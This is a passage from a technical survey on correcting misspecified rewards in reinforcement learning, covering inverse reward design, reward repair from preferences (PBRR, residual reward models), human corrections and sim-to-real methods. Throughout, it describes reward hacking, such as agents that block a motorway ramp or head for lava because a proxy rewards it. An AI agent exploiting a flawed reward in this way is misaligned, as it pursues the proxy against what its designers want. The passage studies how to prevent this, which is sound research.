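$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\int\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi')\,d\tilde w'$$

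where the integral covers every proxy $\tilde w'$ that the designer could have written, and $\tilde\phi'$ are the features that proxy would produce. The constant $\beta$ describes her skill. At $\beta=0$ she picks a proxy at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the belief about the true weights after seeing the proxy:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

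Suppose Alice's map has a dirt route and a shorter grass route, and half of the proxies she could write lead to each. She writes one that leads to the dirt route. The true return of the dirt route is 5, and that of the grass route is 3 if grass is harmful and 6 if it is harmless. With $\beta=1$, she would write a proxy leading to the dirt route 88% of the time if grass is harmful and 27% of the time if it is harmless. Her choice therefore raises the probability that grass is harmful from 50% to 77%. The numerator is $e^5$ under both hypotheses, so the update comes entirely from $Z(w)$, which accounts for what the other proxies would have achieved. Lava affects neither route's return, so the belief about lava does not change.

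The constant is easy to compute with two routes, but in general it is an integral over infinitely many proxies, and each proxy requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies and plans for each. The second integrates over trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from demonstrations. The robot's belief is then the same as if it had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces.

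### Planning with an uncertain reward

Now suppose that the simulator has no lava and that, given the proxy, the true reward is equally likely to include no penalty for crossing lava or a penalty of 10. In the real world, a shortcut over lava earns 6 more reward than a detour, before any lava penalty.

| | Lava costs 0 | Lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | +6 | −4 | +1 | −4 |
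| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. It would do the same if the penalty for lava were certain to be 5, so the uncertainty has no effect on its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. Their robot samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample, which here is the detour.

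The route that worst-case planning chooses depends on which behaviour is scored as zero. The table scores the detour as zero. If the shortcut is scored as zero instead, the detour is worth −6 or +4, depending on the hypothesis, so the worst case favours the shortcut even though the robot's beliefs have not changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing routes with the robot's average behaviour in the training environment. The robot then keeps to familiar behaviour when it is unsure, much as an occupancy penalty keeps a policy near its reference policy. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled reward function seldom penalises every unfamiliar terrain.

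Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, as well as those that are bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a related caution during training, to weaken updates where the proxy is probably far from the true reward.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and the experimenters recorded how often the robot entered it. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation and planned for the worst case.

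In the simplest version, the robot could identify lava, but the proxy's weight on it was arbitrary. A second version modelled reward hacking with two sensors whose readings matched on every terrain during training. On the test maps, lava produced the target's reading on one sensor and grass's reading on the other. The literal robot could head for a lava cell if it was closer than the real target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified as one. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both versions.

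Two harder versions had no lava feature. Each terrain produced a noisy pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer never considered the pattern for lava. In one version, the proxy was a linear formula fitted to the numbers for 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The results were much like those of the simpler versions, because many formulas that fitted the familiar terrain equally well gave lava different rewards. In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy scored the labels. Every robot did worse in this version. The classifier could label lava as a target, and inferring the reward from labels made it harder to recover how uncertain that reward was.

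Because the experimenters supplied the proxies themselves, the Lavaland experiments show how well the inference works when its assumptions hold, but not that human designers choose rewards the way it assumes.

### What one real trial adds

Caution keeps the robot off the lava, but only new evidence can show whether the shortcut is acceptable. Suppose engineers let the robot head for the shortcut in a real trial while a person stands by. If lava is bad, the person stops the robot with probability 0.9. If it is harmless, the person still stops it with probability 0.05. After a stop, the belief that lava is bad is

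$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.05}\approx0.947$$

and crossing is worth $6-9.47$, or about −3.5. A robot that maximises expected reward now takes the detour as well. If the person lets it pass, the belief falls to about 9.5% and crossing is worth about +5.

The worst-case robot may still refuse to cross after a trial without a stop. If it draws ten reward functions from the posterior, there is a 63% chance that at least one penalizes lava. With 50 draws, the chance is over 99%. More samples make the robot more cautious, so engineers should choose the number deliberately.

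### Choosing questions by expected information

The lava trial is informative because the two hypotheses predict different reactions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use this property to select questions for the designer. They measure uncertainty by its entropy $H$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The expected information from a question is

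$$I=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be, because of noise, if the true reward were known. In the lava trial, the probability of a stop is 47.5%, so the first term is 0.998 bits. The second is 0.378 bits, which leaves 0.62 bits of information. Suppose the engineers instead ask the designer to choose between two rewards that she can't tell apart. She is equally likely to pick either one, whatever the true reward is, so both terms are 1 bit and her answer gives no information. If the engineers always picked the option with the least predictable answer, they would ask this question rather than run the lava trial.

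Expected information can differ from practical value. If the shortcut saved 12 instead of 6, crossing would be right under both hypotheses, so gaining the same 0.62 bits would not change the decision.

In active inverse reward design, each question offers a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a program that books flights. Alice would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, her proxy correctly leads the program to a \$7 non-stop daytime flight, so she doesn't notice that the proxy has no penalty for overnight flights. The next question offers two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One leads to a \$6 overnight flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight. When Alice prefers the second, the program learns that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more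 than \$2 to her. Neither flight is her favourite, so she would never have compared them if she had been asked only for her best reward.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight booking and on a navigation task, each with 20 features, and measured regret in 100 new environments. Small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Questions chosen for their expected information did better still. A variant in which the designer adjusts the weights of one or a few features, while the program fixes the rest, also worked well. But all the answers came from a simulated designer with the same error rate that the inference assumed, so the results don't show how well people would answer.

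The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, as Mindermann and colleagues point out. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this with a program that proposes new environments, each expected to reveal the most about the true reward. The designer revises the proxy until the agent behaves well there. In tests with simulated designers and a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane, this led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the most nearby cars and obstacles. Some of the useful environments looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the current reward led to a crash.

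He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for the car. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road. They also exposed near misses that broke none of the rules. But the program can only propose environments from the set it is given, so someone still has to include lava in that set. Engineers who want to improve the simulator would choose trials differently, for example where its predictions are least reliable.

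### One proxy per environment

Designers usually tune a single reward for all their test environments, and fixing the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each. They treat the $N$ proxies as independent pieces of evidence about one true reward and multiply their likelihoods:

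$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\ \propto\ P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)$$

The robot then plans with the average of this posterior. Unlike the worst-case robot, it does not account for uncertainty, because the goal is to make reward design easier.

Ratner and colleagues tested the idea with people recruited online, 30 for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. Each participant adjusted sliders once for all environments together and once for each environment separately. Adjusting them separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. It still led to less regret when the single proxy also went through inverse reward design, so the gain didn't come only from treating a reward as evidence.

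Further studies in the grid world varied the number and difficulty of the environments and found smaller reductions, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. Each environment was about as hard as the whole problem when it contained all five, and both methods were easy when it contained only two. Participants saw the desired route on the screen before they started, so the studies show that people can express a known goal more easily in pieces. Real designers may be unsure what they want.

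### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Even with a person standing by, the lava trial carries a 5% chance that the lava is bad and the person fails to stop the robot. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids such trials by asking people to judge imagined behaviour. Its method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded data how the environment responds to actions. It then generates trajectories from this learned simulator, a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several reward models learn from the labels. This cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.

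ReQueST searches for four kinds of trajectory:

- those on which the reward models disagree most
- those with the highest predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger
- those least like anything the person has already labelled

One experiment used a square area with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. The first high-reward trajectories went past the goal into a corner, because the reward models had wrongly extrapolated from the demonstrations that going further was better. Labels for that corner corrected the error before any agent acted on it. The final reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained on real trajectories from the training environment recognised none of the unsafe states, and their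 agents failed 75% of the time.

The experiment was designed to suit ReQueST. A program supplied the labels, and ReQueST could request labels for any position in the square, including ones the agent could not have reached in one step. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than methods that used real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with human contractors, using a virtual arena as the "real" environment. The agent's task was to collect apples near an unfenced edge. The contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the learned simulator, but only 10 hours judging imagined trajectories. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. A conventional agent ate all three, but only after falling off the edge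 more than 900 times. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and those that remained were the contractors' own falls while exploring.

Rahtz and colleagues note that the method requires people to recognise danger when they see it. It also works best when there are warning signs before a disaster. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor gives no such warning, because it goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. A simulator learned from places without lava is also unlikely to generate any. It can place a known hazard in a new position, but only if someone has already recorded that hazard or something like it.

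### When the proxy fails in its own training environment

All versions of inverse reward design assume that the proxy works fairly well where the designer tested it. The mean-speed reward from the traffic example violates this assumption, because a large network that optimises it blocks the ramp in the simulator where it trained. The inference would therefore count the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designers want. One fix is to compute $\tilde\phi$ from behaviour that the designers have watched and approved, such as a small network merging its cars. The inference would then treat blocking the ramp, like crossing lava, as something the designers never considered.

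Common practice gives the assumption some support. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight projects whose authors described their process tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Such designers stop when the training behaviour looks right, which is roughly what the likelihood requires. But only one of the ten papers examined in detail fully described the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Without such records, nobody can reconstruct the behaviour the designer saw.

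Some designers also fail to find a good proxy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) bases its user study on Hungry-Thirsty, a small test environment where earlier research had found that practitioners struggle with reward design. A lower $\beta$ allows for a poorly chosen proxy. In Alice's example, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 lowers the belief that grass is harmful from 77% to 59%. Asking simpler questions, or considering one environment at a time, should help a designer choose well.

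Marklund and colleagues, in their work on catastrophe, instead assume that the proxy, given the true reward, does not depend on the environment in which the agent acts. If designers wrote down weights close to the true ones without any environment in mind, a missing lava penalty would be evidence that lava is harmless. Inverse reward design leaves open whether lava is harmful only because it assumes that Alice was looking at maps without lava.

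### When the true reward is outside the assumed family

Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. If the robot considers only rewards that don't penalize lava, it has to treat a stop as one of the person's occasional mistakes. Mindermann and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a true reward that depended on combinations of features. When the inference wrongly assumed a simple weighted sum, uncertainty became low but regret in new environments stayed high. In a related example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, and a weighted sum of those values is unlikely to come close to what the designer wants.

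The natural remedy is a richer family of rewards, which need not make the questions harder. Mindermann and colleagues were able to infer a reward with hundreds of interaction terms from questions about simple weighted sums, because the inference uses only the behaviour that each option produces. He and Dragan let the designer add a feature halfway through, and the program then reinterprets all the earlier proxies using the longer list of features. Other methods keep the proxy and learn a correction to add to it.

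Surprising trial results can also reveal that a hypothesis is missing. If the robot assigns zero probability to lava being harmful and the person stops it in all three trials, its model can only explain the stops as a coincidence with a probability of one in 8,000. Engineers who see such a result should suspect that the list of hypotheses is incomplete before they suspect that the person made mistakes.

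### When people make the same mistake repeatedly

The calculations treat mistakes as independent, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may have systematic biases. In the lava trial, if a nervous supervisor stops the robot half the time even when lava is harmless, a stop raises the belief that lava is bad only to 64%, and the expected reward for crossing is about −0.4 instead of −3.5. Repeated trials make the error worse. At the assumed rates, three stops would raise the belief above 99.9%, but if the supervisor always stops a robot near lava, the stops provide no information, however many there are.

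Engineers can measure supervisors' error rates instead of assuming them. Twenty runs over ordinary dirt, with no lava, would usually distinguish a supervisor who stops the robot 5% of the time from one who stops it half the time. A supervisor who is nervous only near lava would still pass this test, so it helps to have several people supervise the trials.

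## Repairing a reward model with preferences and measurements

Inverse reward design uses the written proxy as evidence about the true reward. Engineers can also keep the proxy and learn a correction to add to it. In the motorway example, the correction may only need to lower the score for parking on the ramp.

### A proxy plus a learned correction

Let $s'$ be the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Together the three make a transition, and the true reward of any transition equals the proxy reward plus a correction $g$:

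$$R(s,a,s')=\tilde R(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

This equation always holds, because $g$ can take any value. It becomes useful when $g$ is simpler than $R$, for instance when $g$ is zero almost everywhere. A policy trained on the repaired reward will behave well as long as good behaviour earns the highest return, so the learned correction only has to fix errors that would prevent this.

In the tomato-watering grid world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare repairing a proxy reward with learning a reward model from scratch. The true reward counts each tomato once, on the robot's first visit. A repair only has to remove the proxy's reward for visiting the sprinkler, while a model trained from scratch has to learn the whole task. After 1,800 comparisons, one such model rewarded every visit to a tomato, not just the first, and the robot trained on it stayed beside a single tomato.

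The advantage disappears if the proxy contains no information about the task. When the team replaced the proxy with a randomly initialised neural network, their repair method no longer came close to the best possible return in the grid world. In such cases, they recommend learning a reward from scratch.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair or PBRR, repeats four steps:

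1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the original proxy.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy several times each.
3. Ask a judge to compare each run of the trained policy with each run of the reference policy.
4. Fit a correction to all the comparisons collected so far, add it to the original proxy, and return to the first step.

The reference policy can be crude because it serves as a contrast to the trained policy. If the trained policy exploits the proxy, a judge will often prefer the reference policy's runs, even if they are mediocre.

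To fit the correction, PBRR first divides the comparisons into those where the original proxy agrees with the judge and those where it disagrees. It then minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal L(g)=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\tilde R+g)\;+\;\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]\;+\;\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

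Here $g(\tau)$ is the discounted total of the corrections along a run. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for the repaired reward. The second term penalises any correction to either run when the proxy already ranked the pair correctly. When the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, the third term penalises corrections only to the run the judge preferred. Lowering the other run's score incurs no penalty, so the method favours repairing a wrong ranking that way.

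Both penalties apply to a run's total correction, so corrections of +5 at one step and −5 at another can cancel out and go unpenalised, apart from the effect of discounting. The penalties' weights start from 10 and are divided by the number of comparisons in which the proxy agreed with the judge, so as that number grows, the penalties weaken and the judge's choices count for more.

### Why the method lowers high rewards first

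A comparison shows that one run should score higher than another, but it doesn't show which score is wrong. In an invented version of the motorway example, a policy trained on the proxy blocks the ramp, the reference policy merges like a human driver, and the judge prefers the merge.

| Behaviour | True return | Proxy return | After lowering | After raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the ramp | −10 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
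| Merge like a human driver | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Adjust speed early and merge into a gap | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow a car on the motorway to open a gap | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Lowering the score for blocking by 3 and raising the score for merging by 3 both put merging one point ahead. Either change gives the judge's choice a probability of 73%, so the cross-entropy loss is the same for both. The third term of the loss differs, because its squared correction is 9 for raising the merging score and 0 for lowering the blocking score.

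The two repairs lead to different policies in the next round. After lowering, early merging scores highest, so the agent tries something better than anything the judge has seen. After raising, the human-style merge scores highest, so the agent copies the reference policy. The next comparisons are then between the reference policy and itself, and they provide no useful information.

Lowering rewards works well here because the proxy reward for blocking the ramp was too high. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. They construct a case in which PBRR finds the best of $n$ actions after one comparison, while choosing random pairs would take $n/2$ comparisons on average, or 50 for 100 actions.

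The method can stop too soon, as the last row of the table shows. In the second round, the judge prefers early merging to the reference policy. The proxy already ranked them in that order, so the correction barely changes and the agent has no reason to try slowing a car on the motorway, which is even better but has a low proxy score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, in which PBRR beats the reference policy but never finds the best action.

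Fading the penalties should help when a proxy's rewards are too low. In one test, the grid-world proxy penalized the robot for visiting three of the tomatoes, and PBRR still came close to the best return, though it needed more comparisons. With a traffic proxy that gave no reward for speed, PBRR needed only one round. The team presents a pandemic proxy as another test of this kind, but that proxy shrinks a penalty, which makes its rewards too high by the team's own definition.

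### Results in four environments

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in the grid world and in the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments. A program generated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Environment | Reference policy | Runs of each policy per round | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid world | Trained to water only some of the tomatoes | 19 | 361 |
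| Traffic | Imitates a model of human driving | 19 | 361 |
| Glucose | Imitates a standard insulin controller | 39 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Imitates governments' actual strategies | 79 | 6,241 |

A traffic team with 50 real trials would have enough for one round of 38 runs. At a minute per comparison, judging a round would take about six hours in the traffic environment and 104 hours in the pandemic one. The comparisons also share runs, so 361 of them contain much less information than 361 comparisons of separate pairs.

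The baselines included learning a reward from scratch and training on the uncorrected proxy with an occupancy penalty such as chi-squared. The closest baseline was the residual reward model, which Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues introduced in *Residual Reward Models* (2025). It also adds a learned correction to a proxy, but it fits the correction with the ordinary preference loss and compares the trained policy's runs with one another. Two other baselines added an occupancy penalty to a learned reward or a learned correction.

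The main results are averages over three independent runs of the whole procedure, each with a different random seed. After two rounds of repair, PBRR had a much higher true return than every baseline in three environments, but in the traffic environment it only matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline in all four environments, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in each.

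Some baselines eventually caught up with PBRR, but their returns often rose and fell from one round to the next. Without access to the true reward, engineers would need new real-world trials after each round to tell whether it was a good place to stop. PBRR's returns were much steadier in every environment except glucose.

Three seeds are few for results this variable, so the team ran six more for the main methods, though for fewer rounds outside the grid world. In every environment except traffic, PBRR significantly outperformed every baseline in at least one round. This is a lenient test, because each round is another chance to find a significant difference. However, no baseline significantly outperformed PBRR in any environment after the first round of comparisons.

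Residual reward models did badly in the grid world because the runs they compared were too similar. The first policy headed for the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way. Among its runs, those that passed more tomatoes were preferred, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the grid. The next policy went there again and never explored the upper half. PBRR avoided this by comparing the policy's runs with those of a reference policy, which visited other tomatoes.

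PBRR generally needed both the contrast with the reference policy and the new loss. When the team used PBRR with only the cross-entropy term, returns were lower and less stable in every environment. In the grid world, the correction gave high rewards to the reference policy's route, and the robot followed that route while neglecting the tomatoes on the other side. Adding the new loss to the residual reward model, without the reference policy, matched PBRR's efficiency only in the traffic environment.

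Removing a single penalty hurt performance in only two environments. The penalty on pairs that the proxy ranked correctly mattered more for the pandemic, and the penalty on preferred runs mattered more for glucose. Repair seems easy in the traffic environment, since several different methods did well there.

The team used the true reward to choose the best penalty for the baselines with occupancy constraints, but never to choose a policy for PBRR. However, they chose the settings of the reward and correction networks using comparisons that included runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which engineers with a real problem would not have. This helped both the repaired rewards and those learned from scratch, so it probably matters less for the comparison between methods than for how well PBRR would work in practice.

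### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the total regret of a PBRR variant grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round. The theorem assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

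It also requires a more elaborate way of choosing comparisons. The variant keeps track of every policy that could still be the best given the evidence so far. If comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would reveal too little, it switches to the pair of remaining policies about which it is most uncertain. Finding that pair is impractical with neural networks and complex rewards, so the tested version of PBRR, which the theorem doesn't cover, always compares against the reference policy.

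A second theorem does allow for a fixed reference policy. It states that if retraining leaves the policy unchanged from one round to the next, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. But it assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and compares runs by regret, which is how far the decisions in each run fell short of the best available. For example, a run in which a car merges perfectly and then meets a queue caused by an accident has a low return but no regret.

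The proof uses the fact that the trained policy is optimal under the repaired reward. Its runs therefore have no regret under that reward and can't rank below any of the reference policy's runs. The method has already compared these runs, because the policy was the same in the previous round. The theorem also assumes that the repaired reward agrees with the judge on every pair. Each run of the trained policy therefore has no more true regret than any run of the reference policy, so its average true return is at least as high.

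This theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiments either, because their simulated judge compared returns instead of regret and sometimes made mistakes. The theorem also doesn't establish whether or when the policy will stop changing.

### Real judges and longer training

PBRR's results depend on labels from a known true reward, which designers lack. The team argues that experts' comparisons would have cost too much, and it tested sensitivity to noise in the grid world. Increasing the noise parameter by 10% had no effect, but doubling it reduced performance. Doubling turns a judge who is right 90% of the time on a given pair into one who is right 75% of the time. These mistakes were random, whereas a human judge might always prefer smooth-looking traffic and never notice the queue on the ramp.

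Another difficulty is that the first policy to be judged is the one trained on the faulty proxy. In a real trial, it could block the ramp or withhold insulin from a patient. Engineers could have people compare simulated runs first, and run real trials only with policies that pass.

A repaired reward may also fail under longer training, as it did in the glucose environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest training a new policy for the same number of steps as during repair. Longer training probably leads to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover, so engineers who want to train for longer should collect another round of comparisons first.

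### Residual reward models on a robot arm

Cao and colleagues designed their residual reward model for robots and tested it mainly on simulated tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door. The initial reward was a simple handwritten formula, a program written by the language model GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The correction network takes this initial reward, the state, and the action as inputs.

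The correction at each step lies between −1 and 1, and the method rescales the initial reward to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If one step scores 3 and another scores 0, the correction can bring them no closer than 2 and 1, so it can't reverse their order. It can still reverse smaller differences, or differences that add up over many steps. In one test, the team reversed the sign of the initial reward, and the robot still reached a 100% success rate.

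The method needed fewer labels than PEBBLE, which learns a reward from preferences alone. When the researchers cut the number of comparisons per update from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the residual models with handwritten or GPT-5 rewards stayed at 85% or above. Wrong labels were a greater problem than fewer labels. The researchers tested them on the button task, with a different preference method as the baseline. The residual model with a handwritten reward succeeded 98.8% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 46% of the time when 15% were wrong. The baseline's success rate with 15% wrong labels was 2.3%.

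Five volunteers also supplied 400 comparisons for a simulated window-opening task, and the residual model again learned faster than PEBBLE. But the screen showed the volunteers each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so their choices were not independent of the program's scores.

The team then tested policies on a real Franka arm. They trained each policy in a simulator with computer-generated preferences and transferred it to the arm without further training. In the hardest task, the arm had to pick up a block and bring it to a target.

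| Task | Training steps in simulation | PEBBLE, real success | Residual reward model, real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick and reach | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick and reach | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

Cao and colleagues report five seeds with 20 real runs each for every figure, which makes 100 runs. But 100 pass-or-fail runs can't give a result of 33.3%, and all the success rates fit 60 runs better. Either number of runs is enough to establish the difference on the hardest task, but not the five-point differences on the other two.

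These real trials tested the policies but did not correct the reward, because all the preferences came from the simulator. A policy trained for 800,000 steps would have used 8,000 comparisons, at a rate of 50 every 5,000 steps.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that residual reward models work well on these robot tasks because the initial reward already leads the arm towards the goal. The success with a reversed reward complicates this explanation. They tested residual reward models with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from the original and did not test PBRR on robot arms, so the results don't show which method would work better on a new robot task.

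### Learning power use from a real battery

People can't judge everything from a recording. Two four-legged robots may walk much the same way while one drains its battery faster, and common simulators don't model the battery accurately. In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) measured a robot's power use and turned the measurements into a reward.

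Engineers usually estimate a robot's power use by adding the mechanical power of the motors to the heat they produce. This omits other losses in the motors and electronics. Nai and colleagues instead recorded the battery current of a Unitree Go1 robot as it walked. They trained a neural network to predict that current from the force and speed of each motor, which the simulator can supply. They then included the negative of the predicted current in the simulation reward, alongside the existing reward for walking.

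A KL penalty kept each new policy close to its starting point, to make it harder to exploit the network's errors. That also limited the improvement in any one cycle, so the team repeated the process:

1. Run policies on the real robot and record the current.
2. Retrain the network on all the recordings so far.
3. Train several new policies in simulation, with different penalties and different weights on the predicted current. Some start from the original policy and others from the best one so far.
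4. Choose the six with the lowest predicted power use and test them on the robot. The best becomes a starting point for the next cycle, and recordings of all six go into the data.

The team ran four cycles with six policies each and collected 384,000 measurements, a little over two hours of walking at 50 measurements a second. They switched between the new policy and the original one every 80 seconds on the same robot to reduce the effect of changing conditions.

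For comparison, they trained policies with the usual formula, tried more settings, and tested the best 24 on the robot, the same number as in the four cycles. The table gives the reduction in power relative to the original policy. The net figures exclude the power the robot uses when its motors are idle.

| Walking speed | Formula, net saving | Learned from measurements, net saving | Learned from measurements, total saving |
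|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11.8% | 28.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.8 m/s | 6.2% | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| 1.1 m/s | 5.0% | 24.2% | 19.4% |

The final policy cut net power by 24–28% and total power by about 20%. The team chose policies by their results at 0.8 metres per second, which could exaggerate the saving at that speed. But the savings at the other two speeds were similar, so selection can't explain most of the improvement. The robot also finished a 400-metre indoor route and a 500-metre outdoor route with more charge left than with the original policy.

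The formula was often misleading for choosing among policies optimised for it. Among the policies that the team tested on the robot, those with larger predicted savings tended to have smaller real savings, and many increased power use. The learned network's predictions correlated positively with real savings, but were too inaccurate to identify the best policy without real trials.

Savings grew over the first three cycles and fell slightly in the fourth. Nai and colleagues suspect old recordings caused the drop, because the network still had to fit movements the robot no longer made. Giving those recordings less weight might help, but discarding them could let the robot return to old movements that the network would then predict badly. The team tested only one type of robot, on flat ground and with one objective, so it's unclear how much data would be needed to handle noise or motor wear.

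This experiment is the clearest example here of real measurements repairing a reward. It worked with only 24 policies tested on the robot because each trial supplied thousands of current readings. A single rating of good or bad per trial would have provided far less data for the same walking time.

### Correcting actions instead of rewards

A person watching a car drift towards a barrier may find it easier to say "brake now" than to compare two whole journeys. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) combine such corrections with a proxy reward. Their method, ICoPro, shows a person short clips of the agent's behaviour and lets them pick a moment and name a better action.

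ICoPro trains a network that predicts the return from each available action. It first adjusts the network so that the person's chosen action scores higher than the others by a fixed margin. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy reward then spreads the effect to earlier steps, while the method continues to enforce the person's choices. In unlabelled states, it uses the network's highest-scoring actions as provisional labels, which keeps the policy from changing too quickly.

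On a simulated motorway and a set of Atari games, people or programs labelled at most 1% of the agent's steps. In most tests with simulated advisers, ICoPro matched or beat methods that used only the proxy or only the advice. For the motorway task, Jiang and colleagues collected 500 corrections from people and combined them with a proxy that penalised only crashes. The resulting policy crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for a policy that only imitated the corrections.

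ICoPro changes the agent's estimates of its actions but not the proxy reward. Engineers who later train a new agent on the same proxy have to apply the corrections again, whereas they could reuse a repaired reward directly.

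## Correcting the simulator with real experience

If a robot slips because its simulator assumed too much friction, repairing the reward does little to help. When most of the error comes from the gap between simulation and reality, engineers can leave the reward unchanged and use real runs to correct the simulator or to decide how much the policy should rely on it.

### Fitting the physics or randomising it

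System identification means estimating a simulator's physical parameters, such as masses, friction and motor strength, from measurements of the real system. In the earlier example of the car on a wet road, the simulator's braking parameter is 4 m/s², but the real value is 3 m/s². Correcting it raises the simulated stopping distance at 25 m/s from 78 metres to 104 metres, which matches the real distance. The correction holds only while the road stays wet, and engineers can make it only because the simulator has a braking parameter.

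Domain randomisation trains one policy across many versions of the simulator, in the hope that reality resembles some of them. Before each simulated run, a program draws the physical parameters $\xi$ from a probability distribution $p_\phi$, and training maximises the average return over these draws:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J_\xi(\pi,\tilde R)\big]$$

Suppose the car can brake at between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared, depending on the road. Its stopping distance then ranges from 125 metres down to 62.5. A policy that can't tell which road it is on has to brake 125 metres before every junction to be sure of stopping in time, which wastes time whenever the road is good.

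A very wide distribution can also prevent a policy from learning its task. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while they varied the position of the cabinet. The arm learned the task when the standard deviation was 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it learned only to reach the handle, not to open the drawer. In another task, a wide distribution included pegs too big for their holes, which no policy could have inserted.

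### SimOpt

Experts usually choose the distribution by hand. Chebotar and colleagues' method, SimOpt, adjusts it to match a few real runs:

1. Train a policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution.
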